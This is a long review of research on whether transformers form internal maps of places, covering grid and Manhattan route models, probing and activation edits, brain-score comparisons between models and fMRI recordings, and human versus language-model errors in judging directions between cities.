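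These tests suggest, but don't quite show, that the model uses the coordinates. The erasures stop having an effect at the layer where the probe performs best, but Baumgartner and colleagues didn't edit the coordinates directly.

The planning model had no comparable layout. It gave nearly identical representations to places that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid. When the researchers erased the direction words, its accuracy recovered gradually across layers, so it was still relying on those words late in the network. It solved every problem of the type it had trained on, but only 3.6% of straight routes across a 5 × 5 grid. The hybrid solved 78% of those routes and 42% of all routes tested on the larger grid. Its representations formed a noisy grid that collapsed into columns by layer 12, and it depended on the direction words as the planning model did.

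A planner has little need for a map on an open grid, because it can find the right moves by adding up the ones between the start and the goal in the walk it receives. If those moves are east, north, east and south, the north and south cancel out and the shortest path is two steps east. But the planner also has to name the places along the way.

However, the models differed in more than their task. The exploration model was trained on much longer walks, and its training corrected every prediction, while the planners' training corrected only their answers. Either difference could have helped a map form.

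Transformers trained to plan routes can develop a kind of map when the task requires one. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to find the only path through a maze from a list of its connected squares. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and found features for individual connections. When they switched on the feature for a missing connection, the model could change its route as if the connection existed. Switching features off worked less well.

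Earlier attempts to intervene on maze-solving networks with directions from linear probes had failed. Spies and colleagues suggest a reason based on one of their two models, which represented each connection with a specific feature plus another that all connections shared. A single probe direction would have disturbed both. A failed intervention may therefore mean that the researcher changed the wrong thing. The features record which squares connect, not where the squares are, but a planner needs those connections when walls make it impossible to find a route by adding up moves.

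### Good directions, impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used a harder test than a grid, the streets of Manhattan. They trained transformers on routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, without coordinates. One set of routes followed shortest paths, another followed shortest paths after random changes to street lengths, and a third consisted of random walks.

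All the models nearly always chose legal turns, and 96% to 99% of their routes were valid. A probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. Vafa and colleagues argued that tests of single moves are too easy. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

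Vafa and colleagues' own tests compare longer continuations. Two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same further moves, and the compression score measures whether the model treats them alike. The distinction score measures whether the model finds the continuations that are possible from one intersection but not from another. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the model's moves with random legal ones.

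| Training routes | Legal next moves | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 1% detours | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the street map implied by the models' routes. Even for the random-walk model, the map needed flyovers and streets that ran in a different direction from their labels. Adding errors at the same rate to correct routes gave a map much closer to the real one, so scattered errors couldn't explain the result. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering Manhattan's street map.

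### A sound map and an unreliable position

Later work found different results, at least for random walks. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found that training hadn't settled after one pass through the random-walk data, so they made six. With 75% random detours, a standard transformer then produced valid routes in 85% of cases. A transformer that also learned to predict its own next internal state reached 95%, and its reconstructed map had only sparse, mostly local errors.

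Better training objectives made less difference on shortest paths. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), the best new objective raised compression from 0.11 to 0.14 and the share of valid routes with 1% detours from 0.69 to 0.73.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of Vafa and colleagues' random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activity over many visits and subtracted the overall average. By comparing new activity with the resulting vectors, they identified 99.6% of intersections correctly on at least nine visits in ten.

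The vectors also contained a geographical map. A linear probe fitted to 80% of the intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of the rest with an R² of 0.988. In an untrained network with the same architecture, the figures were 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. The untrained scores are probably this high because routes through neighbouring intersections share many starts and destinations, so their average inputs are similar. Beckmann and colleagues showed that the model uses the intersection vectors and the direction of the destination, but they didn't test whether it uses the geographical map.

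To test the intersection vectors, they used cases where the taxi was one move from its destination. They subtracted the vector for its current intersection and added the vector for another intersection, also one move from the destination but on a different side. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new intersection. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of cases when they used the vectors of random intersections.

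Beckmann and colleagues identify a "goal compass", a two-dimensional plane of activity in which the angle follows the bearing from the taxi to its destination. When they set this angle, the model travelled in the chosen direction, with a median error of 18° over up to 12 moves. For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, removing the plane reduced the share of successful routes from 94% to 23%, but over 99% of moves were still legal. Removing a random plane had almost no effect. Without the goal compass, the model could therefore still follow streets but was worse at choosing between them.

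Beckmann and colleagues trace the model's mistakes to overlap between the intersection vectors. More than 4,500 of them lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so activity for one intersection partly activates others. The model makes most of its mistakes late in long routes, when it is still far from the goal, which rarely happens in training. The signal for the true intersection then weakens and the signal for another can exceed it, so the model may choose a move that is legal only at that other intersection.

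Many such confusions are harmless because the vectors are grouped by legal moves, as the vectors for places were in the last layers of the exploration model on the grid. For 91% of intersections, the vector was closer to the average for intersections with the same legal moves than to the average for any other group. If the model confuses two intersections in the same group, its next move is still legal.

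When the researchers strengthened the signal for the true intersection after every move, success on a test with deliberately unhelpful detours rose from 63% to 72%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These improvements were partial, so overlap may not be the whole explanation. The researchers also found that the compression score depends on more than whether a model recognises the same place. They examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the compression test, and the model's activity identified the shared intersection correctly in all of them. Moving the destination further away while keeping the routes the same lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17.

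Vafa and colleagues were right that the random-walk model fails under detours, but they went too far in inferring that it lacks a coherent map. The impossible streets came at least partly from the model losing track of its position on a good map. Longer training seems to have improved this tracking more than the map. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original compression test on Teoh and colleagues' standard model, the model also scored 0.52 but confused intersections only about a third as often.

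### Maps that stay unused

A model can also form a map that has little influence on its answers. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four pretrained language models random walks on hidden grids, with ordinary unrelated words as place names. As the walks grew longer, the models' representations of the words came to match the layout of the grid.

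The models reliably continued a walk when their answer came directly after it. They struggled when the walk was in a user's message and a few formatting symbols came before the answer, even though their representations matched the grid equally well. They also did poorly when they had to infer a rule from examples, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it. Their accuracy on a 4 × 4 grid was about 40%, but some models exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so inferring the rule was only part of the difficulty.

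Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if a model doesn't use it for the task. They also tested leading reasoning models of the time, which write out intermediate steps. These models had some success but were unreliable.

### One city, different representations

The Manhattan models also test whether models that learn about the same world form the same representation. The models trained on noisy shortest paths and on random walks had the same architecture and learned about the same streets. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 17.1% of intersections in the noisy-path model, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk model. Both had a working goal compass, with steering errors of 23° in the noisy-path model and 18° in the random-walk model. The noisy-path model trained on more text, about 8.4 billion tokens against 4.7 billion, but its data contained a third as many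 routes.

Despite the low figure, the goal-trained models do contain information about position. In the model trained on exact shortest paths, a trained probe identified the current intersection 92% of the time, while comparison with the average vectors did so 54% of the time. But the probe was a worse guide to what the model uses, since edits along its directions made the model act as if it were at the new intersection in 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the average vectors.

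A task-constraint explanation fits these results. On a direct route, a model can often predict the next turn from the destination's bearing alone. A random walk can leave an intersection by any street, so a model must represent every exit to predict it well. Architecture also matters. Rambaud and colleagues found that transformers with built-in path integration navigated accurately under new conditions where standard transformers failed.

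This counts against the simple idea that the same world always produces the same map, but less so against the platonic hypothesis, which concerns systems that have to do many tasks. Park (2026) tested that condition directly in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. The world was a set of 5,075 real cities, which appeared in the training data only as code numbers. Small transformers learned one or more of seven geometric tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or deciding whether two lines between cities cross.

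Different tasks produced different geometries. Models trained on distances arranged the cities in threads, while those trained on angles arranged them on a surface. A linear probe could recover coordinates from most of the models, so probing alone would not have revealed these differences. Training each model on two or three tasks made their representations much more alike. Average CKA rose to about 0.85 in the later layers, even between models that had no task in common. All the models had the same architecture, so the effect of width on CKA can't explain the rise.

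Park's result is good evidence for Huh and colleagues' argument that training on more tasks makes models' representations more similar. But the tasks were unusually favourable to this outcome, because every answer depended only on the cities' coordinates.

Models that share a map may also extend it differently. Park took a model trained on all seven tasks and trained it further on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When this further training included questions about distance, the model represented the new cities away from its existing map, and a probe's errors in locating them were nearly ten times as large as after training on other tasks. A model trained with the same cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location did not cause the errors.

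## Brain recordings compared with models

Researchers can inspect and edit a transformer's internal representations, but with people they mostly have to record brain activity from outside and compare it with a model's activity for the same material. Many of these comparisons give high scores, but a high score is weaker evidence of shared representations if something else could have produced it. In one influential group of results, much of the score came from the position and length of sentences.

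### From model activity to a brain score

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The signal lags several seconds behind neural activity. Others use electrodes placed on the brain's surface or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields with much finer timing than fMRI.

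An encoding model predicts a brain recording from a neural network's activity. Researchers give the same sentences or pictures to people and to the network, and fit a regression that predicts each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's activity vector. They then predict responses to items left out of the fitting and correlate these predictions with the recording. The correlation is often called a brain score. The method resembles a linear probe, except that it predicts brain activity instead of a property such as latitude and longitude.

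RSA, which here correlates the distances between items in the recording with those in the model, has no weights to fit. It would therefore detect the stretch between networks A and C in the example of the four towns. The regression can undo that stretch, so both networks could predict a voxel equally well. This makes a high brain score evidence of shared information, but weaker evidence of shared geometry.

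Recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model couldn't predict them fully. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best possible score, based on how consistently a person's brain responds to the same item, or on how well other people's brain responses predict that person's. Suppose that 16% of the variance in a voxel's response is repeatable and the rest is noise. A perfect model would then correlate with the recording at √0.16 = 0.4, which is the ceiling. Dividing another model's correlation of 0.3 by this ceiling gives a score of 0.75, but that model predicts only 9% of the variance in the recording, a little over half of the repeatable part.

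### Size, tasks and training data

Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) did the most to popularise brain scores for language models. They compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. The best model, the 1.5-billion-parameter next-word predictor GPT2-XL, accounted for all the explainable variance in one dataset. Models that predicted the next word better also had higher brain scores, and even untrained transformers did surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues took the results as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language, and that the transformer architecture may favour brain-like processing.

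In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 later fMRI studies, 22 of which used encoding models. They reasoned that if models are converging on a representation that brains share, the pressures Huh and colleagues described should also bring models closer to brains.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth found that predictions of brain activity improved with the logarithm of model size, and two other groups also found an advantage for larger models. But larger models usually have longer activity vectors, which give the regression more predictors, much as width inflates CKA. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

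Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Further gains in next-word prediction didn't improve the match. Merlin and Toneva found that some of the match remained after they controlled for next-word prediction and for information about single words, so prediction can't fully explain it.

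To test whether training on more tasks improves a model's match to brain recordings, several studies compared models before and after training to follow instructions. Aw and colleagues reported an average improvement of 6%, while Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit after accounting for model size. Training on several kinds of input, such as text with images or video with sound, improved the match more consistently, though in one study the improvement appeared in language and social regions of the brain but not in visual ones.

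López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies generally, but not uniformly, support the platonic hypothesis. The evidence on model size and performance seems weaker than that. They count the plateau at 100 million words as support, but they set out to test the hypothesis that more capable models match brains better.

Most of these studies compared ready-made models that differ in several ways at once. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues instead trained eight versions of one vision model, DINOv3, which learns from unlabeled images. They compared the models with fMRI recordings from eight people and MEG recordings from four.

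Training raised the models' average correlation with fMRI from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best voxel reached 0.45. Larger models consistently scored slightly higher, with the average rising from 0.096 at 21 million parameters to 0.107 at 1.1 billion.

During training, the models quickly came to predict activity in the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex, but took much longer to predict activity in prefrontal areas. Across 15 regions, the training needed to reach half the final score correlated at 0.91 with a region's distance from V1 and at 0.88 with how much the region expands between infancy and adulthood. The recordings came from adults, so the similarity to human development is only suggestive.

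To test the effect of data, Raugel and colleagues trained three identical networks on 10 million images each. The first was trained on everyday photographs, the second on satellite images and the third on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, but the one trained on photographs matched the brain best, even in V1. All the images showed parts of the same physical world, so the quality of the match depended on which parts a network was trained on. The photographs included public Instagram posts, and people had chosen what to put in them.

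### Translation between people

In the vec2vec experiments, researchers translated between text encoders without matched examples. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used a linear version of that method to translate between different people's brain recordings. Their main result concerns whether human brains share representations, and the translation involves no artificial network.

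The study used fMRI recordings from eight people, each of whom had looked at thousands of photographs that none of the others saw. For each person, the researchers trained an encoder to compress activity in visual cortex into a vector, so that repeated showings of the same picture gave similar vectors. They then grouped each person's vectors into clusters and matched clusters between people by comparing how the clusters were arranged. They used these matches to compute a rotation that mapped one person's space onto another's. A rotation can't stretch a space, so this works only if the two spaces already have similar geometry.

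The test used 515 pictures that all eight people had seen and that were not used in the fitting. They took one person's vector for a picture, rotated it into another person's space and found the nearest vector there. The nearest vector belonged to the same picture 78% of the time, and 82% after they had fitted all eight people's vectors into one common space, compared with 0.2% by chance.

This is strong evidence that people's visual responses share a detailed geometry, although every encoder had the same design and training objective, which may have contributed to the agreement. It isn't evidence of convergence from separate origins, because the eight brains share an ancestry and develop in much the same way. But the agreement between them provides a standard for judging models.

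Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also tested four artificial networks against that standard, giving them an advantage by fitting the maps on matched pairs of pictures and brain responses. With maps restricted to near-rotations, the best network found the right picture 29% of the time. With ridge regression, which can stretch the space, the best reached 51%. Allowing stretching also raised DINOv2's RSA score from 0.24 to 0.57. The networks therefore contain much of the information in the brain responses but arrange it differently. The gap between models and people may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers used only each network's final layer and had trained the brain encoders specifically to produce stable vectors.

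### Brain scores without language

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reexamined the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used, and *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended that work. The team found two separate problems.

One problem was that Schrimpf and colleagues picked the test sentences at random. In the main dataset, people read short passages one sentence at a time, so a regression could be fitted on three sentences of a passage and tested on the fourth. Brain responses close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. The regression can therefore partly predict the response to the fourth sentence if the model merely gives sentences from the same passage similar vectors.

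Hadidi and colleagues measured the effect with a simple model that used no linguistic information. It gave similar vectors to sentences that were close together in a passage and unrelated vectors to sentences from different passages. When they tested on randomly chosen sentences, this model predicted the brain recordings at least as well as GPT2-XL. When they held out whole passages instead, its score dropped to zero because its vectors for different passages were unrelated, while GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

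The change also reversed some conclusions. In the main dataset, GPT2-XL's early and late layers matched the brain best under random splitting, but its middle layers did best when whole passages were held out. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores also disappeared among models that process context, and remained only when the comparison included static word embeddings, which do poorly on both.

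The other problem remained even with better test items. The researchers built a simple predictor from the position of each word or sentence and, for the fMRI datasets, the number of words in each stretch of text. For the main dataset, they added static word embeddings. The table shows what share of GPT2-XL's predictions each alternative could also account for.

| Recordings | Language-free stand-in, random test items | Simple features, whole texts held out |
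|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading passages (10 people) | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Electrodes, reading sentences (5 people) | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| fMRI, listening to stories (5 people) | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The last row means little because GPT2-XL predicted almost none of the brain activity in that dataset when whole stories were held out, so there was hardly any predictive success to explain.

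A sentence's position in its passage and its word count explained over 98% of the brain activity that an untrained GPT2-XL could predict. Feghhi and colleagues worked out why an untrained network carries this information. The network adds a vector for each position to its input, so sentences in the same place in a passage get similar activity. One of its nonlinear steps turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so adding up the activity over all the words gives larger totals for longer sentences. The untrained network's success therefore isn't evidence that transformers are built like brains.

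In the 2024 analysis, simpler features, including word senses and sentence structure, together explained an average of 3.5% of the variance in the main dataset. Adding the trained GPT2-XL model raised this to 3.8%. Neither figure is corrected for noise.

A simple feature such as word position may also predict brain activity because it tracks understanding. In the electrode recordings, activity rises from word to word as people build up the meaning of a sentence. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that small, noisy datasets put large models at a disadvantage. They limit their conclusions to the three datasets. They checked 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one had split its data at random. Studies with longer stories and more data often do find that models that predict the next word better have higher brain scores.

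However, their criticism applies to two results in the review by López-Cardona and colleagues. The 6% gain from instruction training came from Aw and colleagues, and the plateau at 100 million words came from Hosseini and colleagues. Both studies are on the list of those that used random splits, so their results need to be checked with whole passages held out.

Some evidence also suggests that the match depends on language. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that correlations between models and fMRI recordings are specific to models trained on human language, and that they persist when the models' activity is reduced to fewer dimensions. Sentence position alone wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

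### Useful features or a shared goal

Even a reliable match between a brain and a model that predicts the next word wouldn't show that the brain predicts words. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) compared 97 representations of language with brain recordings from five people who each listened to about five hours of podcasts. The representations came from word embeddings, language models, translation systems and programs that label parts of speech or names.

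Antonello and Huth found that representations that were better for predicting the next word also predicted brain recordings better, with a correlation of 0.847. But brain prediction also correlated strongly with how well a representation could be converted into the others, which measures how generally useful its features are. It correlated strongly, too, with how useful a representation was for reproducing one from an English-to-German translation system. The first correlation therefore doesn't establish that the brain's goal is to predict the next word, because the same reasoning would equally support translation into German as its goal.

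They also found that the language models' late layers explained less of the brain's activity than the middle layers in nearly every voxel, even though the late layers are the best at predicting the next word. If the brain's goal were next-word prediction, the late layers should have explained more.

Other researchers had found that brain activity before a word was related to the vector for that word, which they reported as a more direct sign of prediction. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) discusses a simpler explanation from Schönmann and colleagues. Neighbouring words are related, so the brain's response to words a person has already heard can carry information about the next one without any prediction. Antonello and Huth stress that the brain may still predict words, but this type of evidence can't show that it does.

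None of this counts against convergence itself. Huh and colleagues expect training on many tasks to produce features that serve many purposes, and a brain could develop such features even if its goals differ from a language model's. But the purposes in this study were all linguistic, and several of the representations came from models trained on similar text.

### Different models with equal scores

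Very different models can tie for the best brain score, which suggests that the score doesn't identify the model that works most like a brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) tested 47 vision models on fMRI recordings from ten people who had watched about 1,100 three-second video clips. For most brain regions, several models were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The leading models differed in data, objective and architecture. They included V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting missing parts of videos, CLIP, which learns from captions, and a model that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions.

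The regression scores also reached or passed the level at which one person's brain predicts another's. This comparison favors the models, because another person's recording contains noise and a model's activity doesn't. When Höfling and colleagues averaged the recordings of the other nine people, the reference level rose substantially. A model can therefore appear to reach the reference level partly because of how the researchers set it. RSA scores showed no such saturation.

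They then compared models with brains on the relations between regions. Activity in one person's V1 predicts some regions of another person's brain better than others, and this profile is much the same from person to person. A model of V1 should have a similar profile. In particular, it shouldn't predict higher visual areas as well as it predicts V1, because those areas respond to more complex features. No model matched people's profiles as closely as people matched each other, and the V-JEPA models, which had the highest ordinary scores, did poorly on this test for most regions. This is good evidence that a model can predict a region's activity very well without working as that region does.

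Flexible fitting causes a similar problem with behaviour. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* used 20 vision models that had been fitted to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. Each model in turn produced artificial answers, and the researchers checked whether the fitting procedure could identify their source. The best-fitting model was not reliably the one that had produced the answers, even though the source was among the candidates.

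Vision studies can at least check a match against the known order of visual areas, as Raugel and colleagues and Höfling and colleagues both did. Neuroscientists don't yet know the stages of language processing well enough to do the same. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that there is therefore no criterion for distinguishing a real match of mechanisms from a superficial correlation. As a partial remedy, *Back to the Feature* proposes identifying which dimensions of a model's activity produce the match instead of reporting one overall score.

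### Maps remain untested

None of these studies compares a language model's map of places with recordings from the hippocampus or entorhinal cortex, where place cells and grid cells are found. Hadidi and colleagues used recordings from language areas, while the vision studies used recordings from visual cortex and, in one case, areas extending forward to the prefrontal cortex. The participants read, listened or looked at pictures, and didn't have to work out where anything was. A high brain score from such a study therefore doesn't show whether a person and a language model represent the layout of a country in the same way.

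Researchers have compared artificial networks with entorhinal cells, but those networks were trained on navigation and the cells came from mice. To test a language model, researchers could record from a person's hippocampal region while the person judged distances or directions between familiar towns, then compare the geometry of that activity with the geometry of the model's. The comparison would also need to include static word embeddings and a simple list of countries, since both can produce some of the same pattern.

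Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025), in *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, come closer to human maps, though the maps are of events instead of places and the evidence is behaviour instead of brain activity. They collected spoken or written accounts of a daily routine or the story of Cinderella from 1,100 people, and turned each statement into a vector with a commercial text encoder. Similarity between the vectors was a poor guide to closeness in the plot. "Cinderella wears rags" and "Cinderella wears a ballgown" had a cosine similarity of about 0.75, although they belong to different parts of the plot. The ballgown and the carriage made of food, which are next to each other in the plot, had a similarity of only about 0.25.

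Nour and colleagues therefore trained decoders to convert each vector into probabilities for eight events in the story. People paused longer between statements whose event probabilities were further apart, even after the analysis controlled for the distances between the original vectors. The encoder's vectors contained the information needed to build a map closer to the one people were using, but the researchers had to supply the events that organised it.

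## Spatial judgement and inference in models and people

If a language model represents places as people do and uses the representation in the same way, it should answer questions about places as people do, including the questions people get wrong. Shared errors are better evidence than shared correct answers, because any accurate map leads to the same correct answers. People's errors about maps are also large and predictable, which makes them easy to look for in a model.

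### How people distort maps

Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in judged spatial relations*, asked people to show the direction from one American city to another by drawing a line on a circle with north at the top. Most people put Reno, Nevada, northeast of San Diego, California, although it is northwest. Most also put Portland, Maine, north of Portland, Oregon, although it is farther south. Stevens and Coupe proposed that people store the direction between two places only if both are in the same region. In their account, people infer the direction between cities in different states from the positions of the states, so they place Reno east of San Diego because Nevada is mostly east of California. Tversky (1992), in *Distortions in Cognitive Maps*, reports that people made the same error after learning invented maps.

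The psychologist Barbara Tversky had earlier given Stanford students the same drawing task. The results below come from her *Distortions in Memory for Maps* (1981).

| City pair | True position of the second city | Students who put it on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, Rome | Slightly north | 78% |
| Chicago, Monaco | Slightly north | 64% |
| New York, Santiago | East | 80% |
| Miami, Lima | East | 86% |
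| Berkeley, Palo Alto | East | 72% |

Tversky attributes the errors between continents to alignment, in which people remember Europe as level with the United States and South America as directly below North America. She attributes the Berkeley error to rotation, in which people remember San Francisco Bay as running north to south, although it runs northwest to southeast. When she showed 215 other students a true world map and one with the continents lined up, 63% chose the lined-up map as the more accurate.

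In another test, students saw meaningless shapes in a frame and then had to stick cut-outs of them in the same positions from memory. About three-quarters made mainly alignment or rotation errors, whether or not Tversky had warned them about these errors. When the original stayed in view, about half did.

Psychologists disagree about whether these errors come from a distorted mental map. Friedman and Brown (2000), in *Reasoning About Geography*, argue that people mostly reason from facts about regions. Even without a map, someone who knows that Greece is warm and that warm countries tend to be near the equator might guess that Athens is at 15° north, when it is at 38°. *How Do Regional Categories Affect the Potential for Rotation Distortion* (2013) partly supports this view, because it found that regional categories took priority over rotation when both could affect a judgement. But this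 kind of reasoning can't explain all of Tversky's results, because some involved meaningless shapes, about which people have no such facts.

### The same questions put to language models

*Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models* (Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf, 2024) put 14 direction questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, ten times each. Seven were trap questions like the one about Reno, where the positions of the states, countries or continents suggest a wrong answer. GPT-4 was right 33% of the time on the trap questions and 86% of the time on the others. The figures were 16% and 86% for GPT-3.5, and 7% and 89% for Llama-2.

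No model ever gave the expected direction from Portland, Oregon, to Toronto, from Rome to Philadelphia or from Monaco to Chicago. The scoring of these questions is questionable, although the models' answers resemble human errors. Fulman and colleagues took directions from a flat map, on which Philadelphia is slightly south of due west from Rome. On a globe, the shortest route sets out about 30° north of west, so the models' usual answer, "northwest", is defensible. Their usual answers to the other two questions are also defensible. Without these three questions, the scores on trap questions rise to 58% for GPT-4, 28% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for Llama-2, still well below the scores on the other questions.

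The trap questions were also harder for a reason unrelated to regions. Their true directions were on average 12° from due north, south, east or west, compared with 19° for the other questions, so a small error in a city's position was more likely to change the answer. Asking each question ten times doesn't solve this, because a model with a slightly inaccurate map would make the same mistake every time.

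GPT-4's answers about the direction from New York to Quito don't fit the human pattern. Quito is slightly west of New York, although most of South America is east of most of North America. Tversky's students put South American cities too far west, so they would probably have got Quito right. GPT-4 got it wrong all ten times, usually answering "southeast". That answer fits the true positions of the continents, but it errs in the opposite direction from the students. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 always got it right.

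The same team tested GPT-4 on distances in *Evidence for Systematic Bias in the Spatial Memory of Large Language Models* (2024). GPT-4 always chose Pittsburgh over New Haven as the city closer to Philadelphia, although Pittsburgh is about 200 km farther away. Pittsburgh is in the same state as Philadelphia, and people also tend to underestimate distances between places in the same group. But this bias would lead to a wrong answer on only two of the distance questions.

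In *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) reused 22 of the team's questions and added the cities' coordinates to the text. Accuracy rose from 70% to 100% on questions about regions and from 50% to 100% on questions about alignment, though the whole improvement came from about five questions. Accuracy stayed at 0% on questions where the trap involved distances or tilted coastlines, which Truong and colleagues attribute to deeper limits in spatial reasoning. That explanation is doubtful for GPT-5.1, the best model they tested, because it scored 99.9% on calculating distances from coordinates elsewhere in the same benchmark.

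The improvement suggests that the models could compare positions but didn't do so unprompted. Fulman and colleagues had similarly noticed that GPT-4 could state the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto but misjudge the direction between them.

### Why a model might make a human error

A model could put Reno east of San Diego because its internal map has the same distortion as a person's. It could also lack a detailed map and represent only which state each city is in and that California is west of Nevada. Or it could be repeating an error from its training text, since the people who wrote the text misremember maps too. Fulman and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not distinguish such causes.

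A model can also answer correctly by copying. Psychologists have written about the Reno and San Diego question for decades, so the solution may have been in a model's training text. GPT-3.5 answered that question correctly eight times out of ten, but it never correctly answered a less famous trick question of the same type, about Memphis and Milwaukee. Copying would produce this pattern, but two questions are too few to show that it happened.

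Testing a model on invented places would rule out answers copied from its training data. Suppose a text describes an island with a straight west coast and two provinces, Vell in the west and Sorn in the east, separated by a slanting border. The town of Marn, in Vell, is 60 km from the west coast. Tolby, in Sorn, is 40 km from it. A model that compares the distances will say that Marn is further east, while one that relies on the provinces will choose Tolby. If a model chooses Tolby but switches to Marn when the province names are deleted, the names caused the error.

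This would test how a model reasons about a layout it has just read, which may differ from how it uses geography learned in training. To test the latter, researchers could train a model on invented cities, as Park did, and assign the region names independently of the locations.

**Rewording the regions** in questions about real places could show whether errors come from the region labels or from a distorted map. Fulman's questions named the state or country of nearly every city, which may have prompted the models to reason about regions. A researcher could instead describe both San Diego and Reno as cities in the Pacific time zone. Errors caused by the contrast between California and Nevada should then become rarer, while errors caused by a distorted map should remain.

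A distorted map should also produce consistent errors. If a model places Reno too far east, it should underestimate Reno's distance from Salt Lake City and misjudge its longitude, and a probe might find the same displacement in the model's activity. An error copied from human text would affect only the questions that people write about. People may fail this test, since Tversky concluded that "cognitive maps may be impossible figures", whose parts don't fit together on paper.

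Researchers can also measure region labels directly. In *Geo-Alignment of Vague Cognitive Regions*, Karimi, Janowicz and colleagues (2026) divided California into 1,674 squares and asked three models whether the centre of each belonged to Northern or Southern California. They chose this case partly because an earlier survey had asked people the same question. If a model's direction errors matched its own labels in places where those labels differ from people's, that would be strong evidence that the labels caused the errors.

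*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) uses another design that could help. It describes the same spatial relation in different frames of reference, such as compass directions or a viewer's position, and varies the order in which the objects are mentioned. The order matters because people are known to prefer certain objects as anchors. If a model shared only the facts with people, we wouldn't expect it to share these preferences.

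The evidence slightly favours region labels. They explain GPT-4's error about Quito, which a humanlike distortion does not. Probes on Llama-2 also separated countries far better than they ordered places within each country. But the published question sets are small and use real, mostly famous cities, so copying remains possible.

### Directions and routes in newer models

Other tests measure how well models handle directions and layouts, without checking for the errors people make. An early example is *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (Yamada, Bao and colleagues, 2023), which had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 models navigate grids, rings and trees described in words. Accuracy varied a lot with the type of structure, and the mistakes reflected both spatial and non-spatial factors.

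*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited* (2025) tested models on compass directions in invented scenes, such as a person walking along the shore of a lake. For five models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most common wrong answer was the opposite direction. For 11 models it was a direction at right angles to the correct one, which suggests, according to the paper, that the confusion isn't systematic. By contrast, people's errors in Tversky's tasks nearly always went the same way. But the invented scenes had no regions or continents that could bias the answers, so the two sets of errors aren't directly comparable.

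In *TurnBack* (2025), models had to reverse a route. On 300 easy routes, GPT-4o got even the approximate final direction right only about half the time. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) cites work showing that models trained to reason at length still made mistakes when combining directions, such as when working out where A lies from C given the directions from A to B and from B to C.

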